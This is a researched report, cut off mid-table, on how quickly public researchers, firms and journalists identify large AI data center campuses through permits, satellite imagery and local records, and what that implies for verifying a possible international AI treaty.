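# How quickly open-source analysts detected new frontier AI data center construction

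## AI campuses, the people who look for them, and why speed matters to a treaty

An AI campus is one or more neighboring buildings under a single operator that house specialized AI chips, together with the power and cooling equipment those chips need. Companies use these campuses to train new AI models and to run finished ones for customers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that keeps a public database of them, uses a similar definition and generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one site. The choice of boundary affects any ranking by size. *Data Centers 2026*, a survey of the largest campuses by the newsletter Data Center Richness, ranks Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, at the top, but each cluster includes several campuses, and some of the equipment there does ordinary cloud computing.

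Analysts measure the size of a campus in two units. Megawatts of IT power measure the electricity that the computing hardware can draw. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to that figure. H100-equivalents measure computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, which is just under 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second.

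At the end of November 2026, the largest known campus was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 1,246 megawatts and its computing capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest campuses by IT power. The last column is computing capacity divided by power.

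| Campus | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle, where Amazon runs its own Trainium chips, gets about a third less computing out of each megawatt than the other four campuses. Analysts can estimate a campus's power fairly directly from overhead images, because the cooling plant has to match it. To estimate computing capacity, they also have to judge which chips are inside. Epoch AI expects a power estimate to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

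The ranking also changes quickly. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1, an older xAI site in Memphis, held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The increase from there to Colossus 2's 1,475,000 is nearly four doublings in 27 months, which is consistent with that rate.

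A finished campus of this size is easy to recognize. Its chips give off so much heat that cooling equipment has to sit outside the building, usually as rows of rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators, mostly diesel, line the walls, and a nearby substation takes power from the grid. Epoch AI uses these features together to tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) identifies the chillers as the hardest equipment to conceal. Some data centers are harder to recognize. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, and smaller data centers can sit inside existing commercial or industrial buildings and show very little. Builders also install the most telling equipment late, after clearing the ground and putting up the frame and roof, so a site that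 is unmistakable when complete may look like any other large industrial project for much of its construction.

### Who looks, and what they publish or sell

Nobody publishes a complete list of AI campuses. The public learns about them from open-source analysts, meaning researchers, journalists, firms and campaigners who work only from public or commercially sold information. These analysts use much the same sources (permits, company statements, local news, satellite images) but serve different readers, which affects how much of what they know becomes public and when.

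Epoch AI publishes its work for free. It launched its database on November 4, 2025, with 13 sites in the United States, and by the end of November 2026 the database held 99, each with estimates of power, computing capacity and cost. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at the group, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that it does this because insiders have a great deal of proprietary data on AI infrastructure and most other people have none.

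Analysts occasionally discover AI campuses by searching the landscape, but more often somebody else supplies the lead. *The New York Times* alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, and Aterio, a data provider, had already reported the Goodnight campus in Texas. Analysts then used satellite images to find the exact location and follow construction. Epoch AI did find some Amazon and Microsoft sites it had not known about while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio.

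SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industries, sells a far larger dataset. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 6,000 facilities and over 200 companies, and is compiled from property records, permits, public-records requests and satellite images analyzed with the help of software. Cloud companies, chip and equipment makers, and investors buy it as an Excel workbook with quarterly updates. SemiAnalysis advertises that it measures a site long before the owner announces it. That may well be true, since land purchases and permit filings often come before an announcement, but the claim comes without dated cases that an outsider could check. The firm shares some of its findings with a wider audience through its newsletter, part of which is also behind a paywall.

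SynMax, a satellite analytics company, specializes in tracking construction progress. Its *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* reports that the company follows more than 2,600 data center projects at over 680 locations every week, by satellite and with thermal-imaging drones. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) uses this monitoring to review 138 American projects with 2025 completion dates, which made up about 82% of the capacity the country added that year. SynMax says it covers over 95% of the capacity listed by IIR, a commercial tracker of industrial projects. This suggests that the company mostly watches projects already on a list and is best at telling whether they are on schedule. Its data sometimes becomes public through the press. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* relays a *Financial Times* report,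 based on SynMax data, that several large American projects would miss their deadlines by more than three months.

Cleanview comes closer to pure discovery. The company sells a tracker of American energy and data center projects, which now counts 4,649 data centers on 1,567 campuses, most of them far smaller than the sites in the table above. Cleanview says these include projects nobody has publicly announced. Its article *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how three people spent most of a summer building the first version. They read state air permits, developers' websites and investor filings, and looked for stories by local journalists who had sat through county zoning meetings. Owners often hide behind holding companies for as long as they can (Meta, for example, used the name Wildcat LLC), so a site can be public knowledge for some time before outsiders can tell who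 owns it.

Local reporters make many of the first discoveries, though a story about a zoning request may not mention AI at all. Environmental groups tend to get involved once a project affects air, water or power supply. In the best-known case, an aircraft flying for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, photographed 35 gas turbines powering Colossus 1 on March 31, 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the company had permission for 15. The flight exposed the undeclared equipment more than six months after the campus had started running. The campus was already widely known, so this was a different task from finding an unknown one.

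The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organization that atomic scientists founded in 1945, has long used satellite images to study nuclear forces, and its report applies the same methods to data centers. According to the report, images work well for following construction at a known address and for checking a company's claims against what is on the ground, but they work badly for finding data centers from scratch. The buildings can look too generic, and recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. The report's author had also contributed to Epoch AI's database, so the two sources are not fully independent on this point.

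If a site appears only in a paying client's workbook, someone outside the builder knows about it, but there is no public record of when they found out. Dates from public statements therefore show only the latest time by which outsiders knew about a site, and some outsiders may have known months earlier.

### How much of the world's AI computing the public database covers

When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, the 13 sites in it held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI gave this share as about 15%, though the rounded figures give about 17%. By September 16, 2026, the share had reached 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, so the database could be missing between 21% and 70% of the world's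 AI computing.

Epoch AI leaves many sites out of its database on purpose, so that remainder should not be read as hidden. It concentrates on facilities that began operating in 2024 or later, sets a threshold of roughly 100 megawatts of IT power at full size, and adds a planned site only after construction has started and completion looks likely. These rules exclude older data centers full of AI chips and the many smaller ones. Other sites are missing because they have not been researched yet. A local paper may have covered a campus for a year, and Cleanview may have tracked it for most of that time, without the campus having an entry in Epoch AI's database.

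The public has usually heard of a site before it enters the database, since Epoch AI usually starts from somebody else's report. The rise from 15% to 46% in thirteen months mainly measures how fast a small team could document large campuses, many of which their owners had announced themselves. It is not a detection rate, because it can't be used to work out how many large sites have escaped notice. Epoch AI accepts that some sites will be too obscure to show up in news, rumors or existing databases, and expects small sites to be missed more often than large ones.

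Coverage is also thinner outside the United States, even though Epoch AI sets a lower size threshold there. The threshold is lower partly because many foreign sites are much smaller. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's Inner Mongolia campus, one of the largest in China, has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

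### What a treaty's monitors would need

Several proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI would have states declare or limit large concentrations of AI chips. Such an agreement needs a way to detect undeclared campuses, and arms control offers two established tools. National technical means are the satellites and other remote sensors a state uses to check whether others are keeping an agreement. In their 1972 arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspect site that one party demands at short notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, a member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and inspectors may arrive in the country as little as 12 hours after its government is notified. No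 member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

For AI campuses, monitoring and inspection would depend on each other. Ordinary satellite images don't show the chips inside a building, so someone would eventually have to go in and look. But the right to inspect at 12 hours' notice is of no use until monitors have identified a suspicious site. The speed of the arrangement therefore depends heavily on how soon anyone notices the site.

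Governments do not publish what their intelligence agencies know about data centers or when they learned it. The closest available substitute is the public record, which contains dated evidence of when people with modest budgets and no legal powers found large AI campuses. FAS recommends satellite imagery as one layer of verification for future AI agreements, and points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has its own imagery team for nuclear safeguards.

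As a stand-in for treaty monitoring, though, the record is biased in both directions. A major power's intelligence agencies ought to be faster than open-source analysts, because they have better satellites than any newsletter can afford, can intercept communications and recruit sources, and can keep watching places that appear on nobody's list. But today's analysts mostly study builders who are not trying very hard to hide. American developers issue press releases to attract tenants and investors, and they must file for permits that many states and counties put online. A government secretly building in breach of an agreement would suppress as much of this information as it could. Cases in which outsiders found a site without the builder's help are therefore more informative for a treaty negotiator than cases that began with a press release.

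Among the AI campuses Epoch AI was following in late 2025, the time from the start of construction to a full gigawatt of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. But part of a campus can start work long before the whole is finished, and some builders have moved much faster. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that Colossus 1 was built in 122 days. For its successor, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing to February 28, 2025. The first group of chips appeared to be running in an image from October 19, 233 days later. If a company or a government can build this quickly, outsiders may have only months to find a campus before it starts running.

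## The stages of construction and how a detection lag is counted

Published build times for large data centers range from about a year to more than four years. Much of that spread comes from differences in when the count begins. Measuring how much warning outsiders had requires choosing a date when the project started and a date when the data center was running, and there are several possible choices for each.

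### From land purchase to first operation

Before construction starts, the developer secures land and asks the utility for power and the local authorities for permits. Getting from a land purchase to a finished data center can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article in SemiAnalysis's newsletter. Much of that time is spent waiting. A grid connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, most critical electrical equipment takes over a year to arrive, and suppliers quote three to five years for one small part of a large transformer. The waits overlap because experienced builders order equipment while they are still planning. Some install gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid.

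Permit reviews take months and can run late. For a planned Oracle campus in New Mexico, the developer applied on November 17, 2025 for air permits for two gas-fired power systems. State regulators accepted the applications as complete after 66 days and aimed to decide by April 22, 2026. In March they moved the date to July 21, citing about 7,155 public comments and the applicant's plan to amend the filings. Oracle withdrew the applications in April and applied to use fuel cells instead. SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029, partly because the gas pipeline has also had permit problems.

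The first physical work is clearing and leveling the land. SynMax's *The Megawatt Is the Bottleneck* reports that the company has never seen a developer cancel a project after clearing. SynMax sells the tracking data behind this claim and doesn't say how many projects the data covers. The claim is still plausible, since few developers would pay for earthworks before they had land and a plan for power. The time from clearing to the first structure varies widely. Meta cut it to 56 days in 2025 at a site where it put chips in fabric tents.

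The foundations, steel and roof follow the earthworks. The Federation of American Scientists traced these stages in satellite images of a 100-megawatt data center that Khazna, a large Middle Eastern developer, is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Earthworks were visible on October 14, 2024. The foundations were still incomplete nearly six months later, the steel was nearing completion after ten months, and the roof was well advanced after thirteen. Amazon moved faster at New Carlisle, Indiana. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, clearing began on February 9, 2024. By June 23, 2025, the first seven buildings had had complete roofs for more than five months, so they were roofed less than a year after clearing began.

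Cooling equipment and the substation come next, though not always in that order. At Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips, the first building had its chillers by June 28, 2025, thirteen months after clearing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that a 200-megawatt substation from 2022 could supply the first two buildings, and that a much larger one was still unfinished when the first building began running.

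The last stage is fit-out, in which crews install and test the power equipment, server racks and networking inside the shell. It can take longer than the shell itself. In March 2025 DataOne, a developer working for the AI cloud company Nebius in New Jersey, planned to deliver its first 50 megawatts in four months. The shell went up very quickly, but on December 15 workers were still installing the second half of the chillers. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the phase took ten or eleven months in all, which they still consider very fast for the industry.

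The table shows how long four large American campuses took from first clearing to first operation. The Microsoft rows draw on Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. The Wisconsin operating date is when Microsoft confirmed that the first data center was running, as Oladimeji (2026) reported for the data center directory Baxtel.

| Campus | First clearing | First operation | Days | Months |
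|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | May 31, 2024 | September 26, 2025 | 483 | 16 |
| New Carlisle | February 9, 2024 | June 23, 2025 | 500 | 16 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 9, 2023 | October 14, 2025 | 919 | 30 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 14, 2023 | June 23, 2026 | 1,075 | 35 |

Tech Newsday's *AI data centre boom hits supply and power limits in the US* (2026) gives a typical build time of 12 to 18 months, which fits the first two rows of the table. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, the final testing before a site enters service. Fairwater Wisconsin took longer than that, even though the table excludes all planning time. Builders in a hurry can be much faster than any of the four in the table; xAI needed only 233 days at Colossus 2.

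### Build times across many sites

Epoch AI's study, the most transparent attempt to compare build times, dates three milestones at each campus: the start of visible clearing or construction, first operation, and when total facility power reaches one gigawatt. First operation is difficult to date because it happens indoors. Epoch AI looks for official documents, or for images of a finished building with cooling and power equipment in place. By default it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, and it uses a later date if the equipment is still missing by then.

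At Abilene, the 150-day rule gives an earlier date than Epoch AI's estimate. The roof of Building 4 was complete in an image from September 26, 2025, so the rule alone would put the building in operation by February 23, 2026. Epoch AI estimates May 23, three months later, because the chillers were not all in place in January and Oracle's statements in April implied that only the first two buildings were running. At New Carlisle, the rule may give too late a date. Epoch AI's date of June 23, 2025 for the first seven buildings is based on their roofs alone, but DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that seven buildings were running within seven months of September 2024, or by around April 2025. An error of two or three months is small in a forecast of electricity demand, but it matters more here because a site's entire warning time may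 be only a few months.

The study's range of 1 to 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt also depends partly on forecasts. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five of the campuses to pass a gigawatt during 2026, and the one-year minimum was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach a gigawatt in July 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that Abilene had six buildings running on September 10, totaling roughly 860 megawatts including cooling and other overheads, and that it passed a gigawatt only when the last two buildings started around November 1. By these estimates, Abilene took about 29 months instead of the forecast 26.

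One gigawatt is a late milestone for a treaty monitor, who would care about the first building. Abilene's first building had been running for 13 months when the campus reached one gigawatt. *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), from the property news site GlobeSt, describes the same range as the time from construction to operation, which makes the campuses look much slower to start operating than they are.

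SynMax covers far more sites but publishes much less about each. In its review of 138 American projects, SynMax found that the median time to come online was about five months shorter than older planning models assume, and that very large projects now finish about as fast as smaller ones. The review doesn't report the median itself, so readers can't work out a build time from it. The calculation also excludes extreme delays and Meta's tents. SynMax sells build forecasts for individual projects, and it ends the review by inviting customers to replace their outdated models with these forecasts. A shorter median is believable, given how much builders now rely on standard designs and prefabricated parts, but the five-month figure deserves some caution.

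### The arithmetic of a detection lag

First public identification is the earliest dated public statement that ties a specific place to a large AI data center. Two intervals depend on it:

detection lag = date of first public identification − date of the starting event

warning time = date of first operation − date of first public identification

When the lag is counted from the start of construction, the warning time equals the build time minus the lag. If builds have become five months shorter and outsiders detect them no faster, the warning time has also fallen by five months. The warning time is negative if the site was running before anyone outside named it.

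Suppose that on July 1, 2025, a local newspaper reports a large AI data center at a particular address, and that the site starts running its first chips on May 1, 2026.

| Starting event | Date | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | March 1, 2024 | 16 months |
| Permit application | September 1, 2024 | 10 months |
| First clearing | January 1, 2025 | 6 months |
| Power hookup | February 1, 2026 | −7 months |

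All four lags are correct. An analyst who thinks detection is slow could cite the 16-month lag, and one who thinks it is fast could cite the newspaper's report coming seven months before the power hookup. The warning time is ten months regardless of the starting event. The six-month lag from clearing and the ten-month warning add up to a build time of 16 months, close to Abilene's. If the newspaper did not know which company was behind the site, and someone else identified the company on October 1, attribution took nine months from clearing and needs its own entry.

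Land clearing is the best default starting point for comparing detection lags across sites, mainly because so many projects never get that far. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests from large power users for more than 410 gigawatts, over 87% of it for data centers, while the grid's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. SynMax counted nearly 600 projects whose developers claimed they would come online in 2026, totaling over 30 gigawatts, but now expects about 200 projects totaling 10 gigawatts. Counting the lag from the power request would mean either finding some way to exclude projects that are never built or including them, even though failing to notice them is not a missed detection.

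Power hookup can come after first operation, because some campuses run on turbines or an older substation until their main grid connection is ready. The hookup date is still worth recording where it exists, since a site can't run chips without electricity. For conversions of existing buildings, which may involve no clearing, the count starts with the first documented conversion work.

### Errors in the dates

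Satellite images rarely capture the start of clearing. Free low-resolution images arrive roughly every three days, but clouds can hide the ground, and high-resolution images are sporadic (Epoch AI's page on Fairwater Atlanta lists three). If the ground at the invented site was untouched in an image from January 5 and bare in the next clear one, from January 29, clearing began between those dates, and the lag to July 1 is between 153 and 177 days.

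Epidemiologists have the same problem, called interval censoring, when they measure the delay from infection to symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) advises against using the midpoint of the interval, which can bias the result. Using the whole interval in the calculation is safer.

Disagreement over what counts as a start causes larger errors than gaps between images do. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI dates the first clearing to February 2024, while DataCenterNews says construction began in September. The first seven buildings took 16 months by Epoch AI's dates and 7 months by DataCenterNews's account. At Ajman, an image from May 3, 2024, shows two fenced construction yards more than five months before Khazna announced that it had broken ground.

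Analysts can pick out the yards in the Ajman image now because they know what Khazna went on to build there. An old image shows what somebody could have seen on that day, but it counts as a detection only if somebody reported it publicly at the time.

The end of the build is harder to date than the start. Crusoe (2025), the company developing Abilene, says that it began construction in June 2024 and energized the first two buildings within a year, that Oracle began delivering server racks in June 2025, and that the first phase was live on September 30. Some early workloads had run by then, but Crusoe doesn't say when they began. If first operation means the first day any part of the site ran AI chips, it could fall anywhere in the nearly four months from June to the end of September.

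Companies also mean different things by "operational". Epoch AI finds that some use it when a site begins drawing power and others when the computing clusters come online. "Complete" is also ambiguous. King & Spalding's *Building Data Centers Key Considerations*, a law firm's guide to construction contracts, explains that one contractor may hand over a shell with heating and cooling and leave the owner to install the computers, while another delivers everything. Microsoft's chief executive indicated in April 2026 that its Wisconsin campus was going live, but the company did not confirm that the first data center was operational until June 23.

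Some datasets avoid the difficulty by using the date of the first report that a system exists as its date of first operation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analyzes 470 large AI computing systems, usually does this. Its authors expect most of these dates to be a few weeks to a few months late, which is acceptable for studying growth over several years. But if both dates came from such a dataset, the calculated warning time would be zero at nearly every site, because first identification and first operation would be the same event.

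Planned opening dates are no substitute, because many companies don't share them and those that do often miss them. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* describes the developer QTS as an exception because it publishes the status of its projects, and names Amazon, Meta and the Stargate partners among those that do not share timelines. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) summarizes a white paper written with the financial firm Marex, in which up to half of planned sites were running late.

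Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute a similar and widely repeated claim that half of the American capacity due in 2026 faces delay or cancellation. They think the figure consists mostly of speculative projects that nobody should have expected in 2026. Their own forecast of the capacity that the largest cloud companies build for themselves in North America changed by only about 1% in six months. They sell that forecast, so they have a reason to call rival figures wrong, but their examples of empty announcements are specific and easy to check. The two sides disagree about how much capacity will arrive on time, but neither would treat a press release as evidence of an opening date.

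### Announcements that look like detections

A builder's announcement is often the first public identification of a site. For example, the developer Cloudburst announced a campus in San Marcos, Texas, in February 2025 and broke ground in November. The lag from construction start is minus nine months, even though no outsider detected the site. A handful of such cases can pull the average lag down to almost zero. Independent detections, in which outsiders identify a site without relying on an announcement by the builder or its partners, should therefore be counted separately.

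Some announcements do not correspond to a site. The company Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus named Data City, with 300 megawatts due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no news of it since and no sign of work in satellite images. Logging the announcement as an early detection would count a data center that no one appears to have started building.

The opposite mistake is to use the date on which a site entered a database, which makes detection look too slow. Epoch AI's guide to its data lists 96 sites and 576 dated records of construction progress, but no field gives the date on which the public first learned of a site. Someone has to search for that date site by site, and the lag gets shorter if an earlier article turns up.

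### Sites that nobody has found yet

Even with perfect dates, a list of known sites tends to make detection look faster than it is, because it omits sites not yet found. Suppose that developers break ground on five campuses on the same day, and that outsiders find them after 3, 6, 12, 24 and 36 months. The average lag is 16.2 months. An analyst who compiles a list 18 months after the start knows of only three campuses, and their average lag is 7 months, less than half the true figure. A list made at 30 months would include four campuses and average 11.25 months. The average would be right only after 36 months, when all five had been found.

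Epidemiologists call this right truncation. Charniga and colleagues describe an analysis of early COVID-19 cases in which correcting for it raised the estimated average time from infection to symptoms from 3.49 to 4.69 days. The uncorrected estimate implied that a 10-day quarantine would cover 99% of cases, but the corrected one implied that 14 days were needed. They add that in a fast-growing epidemic with fairly long delays, ignoring right truncation can make the average delay look up to 50% too short. AI construction meets both conditions, because the number of sites is rising quickly and a one-year lag is long compared with the few years for which anyone has been building at this scale.

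Growth in construction also makes the average lag look shorter when analysts group sites by date of discovery. Suppose outsiders find half of all sites after 6 months and half after 18, for a true average of 12 months, and the number of construction starts doubles every year. Among the sites discovered this month, those found after 18 months were started a year earlier than those found after 6, when developers were starting half as many projects. This month's discoveries therefore include one site with an 18-month lag for every two with a 6-month lag, and their average lag is 10 months.

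Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by their starting date and following each group forward. For AI campuses, that means taking all the sites where construction began in, say, early 2023 and measuring how long each took to be detected. The drawback is that few campuses of the current size are that old, and the older ones date from a time when builders worked more slowly and fewer people were looking for them.

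The comparison with disease also fails in one respect, because the statistical correction assumes that the second event will eventually happen, and outsiders may never find a well-hidden data center. It's impossible to calculate an average when one of the lags never ends, but it's still possible to calculate a median if somebody knows how many sites there are in total. In the example of the five campuses, an analyst who knew the total could report a median lag of 12 months as soon as outsiders found the third, even if they never found the other two.

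Nobody outside government has that total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that it covered only 10 to 20% of the systems within its definition, many of them much smaller than today's campuses. The dataset accounted for about 43% of Meta's reported stock of Nvidia H100 chips and none of Apple's, partly because some companies publicize their systems and others prefer to withhold details from competitors. Because the more secretive owners are underrepresented, an average lag for independent detections is best read as a minimum.

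## What permits, power requests and local reporting reveal, and how soon

Data center developers in the United States buy land, arrange power and get permits, and most of these steps leave a public record before anyone clears the ground. The earliest records tend to show the location, while the size and owner often become known later.

### Land, zoning and tax breaks

Landowners are usually the first outsiders to hear of a project, because a broker for an unnamed buyer makes them an offer. WPR's *Mysterious land offers* describes one case in Brown County, Wisconsin. A realtor told a landowner that some neighbors had already agreed to sell, but couldn't tell him what the buyer wanted to build. The landowner called around, and the neighbors concluded that it was probably an AI data center. Local officials were still trying to find out what was planned. Guesses like this can be wrong, and the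 offers may not lead to construction, but they can put a location in the news before any official paperwork exists.

Land buyers normally record a deed with the county when the sale goes through. The deed is public and identifies the parcel, but it needn't say what the land is for, and the buyer is often a new company with an unfamiliar name. Developers may also buy options on the land first and complete the purchase only after getting approvals, so the deed is recorded closer to the start of construction.

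Public land is harder to buy in secret. Meta used a company called Wurldwide LLC to pursue about 1,000 acres owned by the city of El Paso, Texas, but the sale and the tax breaks needed a council vote. Meta's name came out at the council meeting, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Meta behind 1,000-acre campus proposal in El Paso, Texas*. The city named Meta in a press release on December 4, 2023. Meta published *Breaking Ground on Our New AI-Optimized Data Center in El Paso* 22 months later, in October 2025.

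A developer whose land has the wrong zoning must apply to the city or county, which normally publishes a notice and holds a hearing before it votes. Searchlight New Mexico's *Grant County residents raise alarm over secretive proposed data center* (2026) reports that residents began organizing after a public notice appeared in the Silver City newspaper. But officials can change the rules in ways that few people will notice. Wisconsin Watch (2026) found that in April 2024 the city council of Menomonie, Wisconsin, redefined "warehousing" in its land-use ordinance to include data centers, 15 months before the city announced a $1.6 billion data center proposal.

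Tax breaks also need a vote in many places, and the agreements can disclose the planned investment, the number of jobs and the schedule. In November 2024 the council of Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, created a special tax district for what turned out to be a Meta data center. The agenda and minutes didn't mention a data center, but the agreement did, so anyone who opened it could have learned of the project three months before the official announcement. Software that reads every attachment to every council agenda would catch a mention like this, which a reporter skimming the agendas would probably miss.

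### Power requests, air permits and building permits

Utilities know about large projects early because developers must ask them whether enough power is available. In DeForest, also in Wisconsin, village staff were working with the developer QTS and the utility Alliant Energy by March 2025, seven months before the public heard of the project. Outsiders usually see such requests only when a grid operator publishes its expected new loads, or when a utility asks regulators to approve a new power line. The records in a power-line case include the route and often the megawatts, but the case can come after the city has already approved the campus.

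Some builders plan to generate their own electricity. Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) counts 74 planned gas plants in the United States, 71 of them entirely new, that would connect directly to data centers. A builder that does this can avoid creating some of the records that come with a grid connection, but its gas turbines still need an air permit.

The diesel backup generators at almost every data center need air permits. The developer applies to a state or local regulator, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Epoch AI finds that applications often also include the address, the owner, blueprints and the number of planned buildings. The Florida company Qlevr applied for an air permit in Salt Lake City in late September 2026. The Salt Lake Tribune's *A new data center could land right next door to homes* (2026) reported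 the street address on November 11, about six weeks later.

Backup generators are a poor guide to the size of the largest campuses. Their capacity used to match a data center's peak demand fairly often, but Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest sites. The air permit applications for OpenAI's campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, cover 45 diesel generators with a combined capacity of 87 megawatts, according to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources page *Port Washington Data Center Proposal*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* projects 902 megawatts of IT power, about ten times what an analyst would have estimated from the generators alone.

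Some air permits require no public notice or comment period. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* found that at least 38 Texas data centers have used these minor permits for on-site power since 2024. More than half gave regulators emission estimates just below the level that would have triggered public input, and several later applied for much larger expansions. A woman who lives next to the Abilene campus told Floodlight that she learned of it only after construction had begun. The permits were on file, so Floodlight could count them, but outsiders had to know to look for them.

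Until recently, federal rules barred developers of major pollution sources from starting construction without an air permit. The Environmental Protection Agency relaxed this in September 2025, according to the law firm Jackson Walker's summary, *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*. Developers may now put up foundations, steel and outer walls while they wait for a permit, but they can't install the generators or turbines. The agency proposed a similar rule in May 2026. Virginia, which has more operating data centers than any other state, issued comparable guidance in January 2026 for the smaller permits that cover backup generators, according to Truthout's *Trump’s EPA Wants to Fast-Track Construction of Gas Plants, Data Centers*. Developers still have a reason to apply early, but an approved air permit is no longer a reliable advance sign of construction.

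A few builders start work without waiting for any permit. In July 2026, Georgia's environmental regulator ordered a data center near Atlanta to stop work when the ground work was already under way, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta data center didn’t have permits to start construction* (2026).

Stormwater permits track the start of construction more closely, because builders need one before they disturb a large area of soil. They may also give a planned end date, which is December 31, 2027 for Oracle's New Mexico campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* uses a date one year later because of how much work remained in mid-2026.

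Building records add detail about the structures but can reach the public late. The Real Deal's *Meta plans $10B El Paso data center campus* (April 2026) described a state filing for the first phase in El Paso, with 12 buildings and five substations. According to the filing, work had begun in November. If nobody had noticed the site before such a report, detection would have lagged the start of work by about five months.

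### Contractors, job advertisements and corporate filings

Contractors sometimes discuss their large projects in public, and Epoch AI used one such statement in its research on Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. But a client can ask a contractor to keep quiet until the client announces the project, so these statements are more useful for following a site than for finding one.

Job advertisements tend to come later still, but they can show that a project is larger than its developer has admitted. On September 8, 2026, Alignment Engine presented its plans for a former paper mill in Chillicothe, Ohio, at a public meeting. Thirteen days later, J News Network's *Behind the “Data Hall”* (2026) used hiring records and corporate disclosures to report much bigger ambitions for the site. The outlet is small and the location was already public, but the method could be more useful for finding conversions,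 because a builder who reuses a factory may never clear any land.

Corporate filings mainly help analysts identify the company behind a project. In Piqua, Ohio, the city approved a data center and a tax abatement while residents knew the developer only as J5 LLC. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* found a single line in J5's corporate filings that pointed to Meta.

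### How long secrecy agreements delay the news

Shell companies like J5 hide a project's owner, and non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) can hide the project itself because officials who sign them promise not to discuss it. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that in most cases officials had signed NDAs and dealt with apparent shell companies. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that the sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 projects in Virginia.

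The nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) that Type Investigations obtained in Louisiana for *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) bar officials from naming the company and give each project a code name. A state representative whose parish is getting an Amazon data center said he had not known about it before the announcement. Some NDAs also require local governments to limit the release of records, according to Quartz (2026), so a public-records request may produce little.

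Wisconsin Watch and Michigan Public give enough dates to measure the delay in five communities. The first four had NDAs and DeForest did not.

| Community | NDA or earliest known talks | Public learned of the project | Months between | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver Dam, Wisconsin | December 2023 | February 2025 | 14 | Under construction by January 2026 |
| Menomonie, Wisconsin | February 2024 | July 2025 | 17 | On hold from September 2025 |
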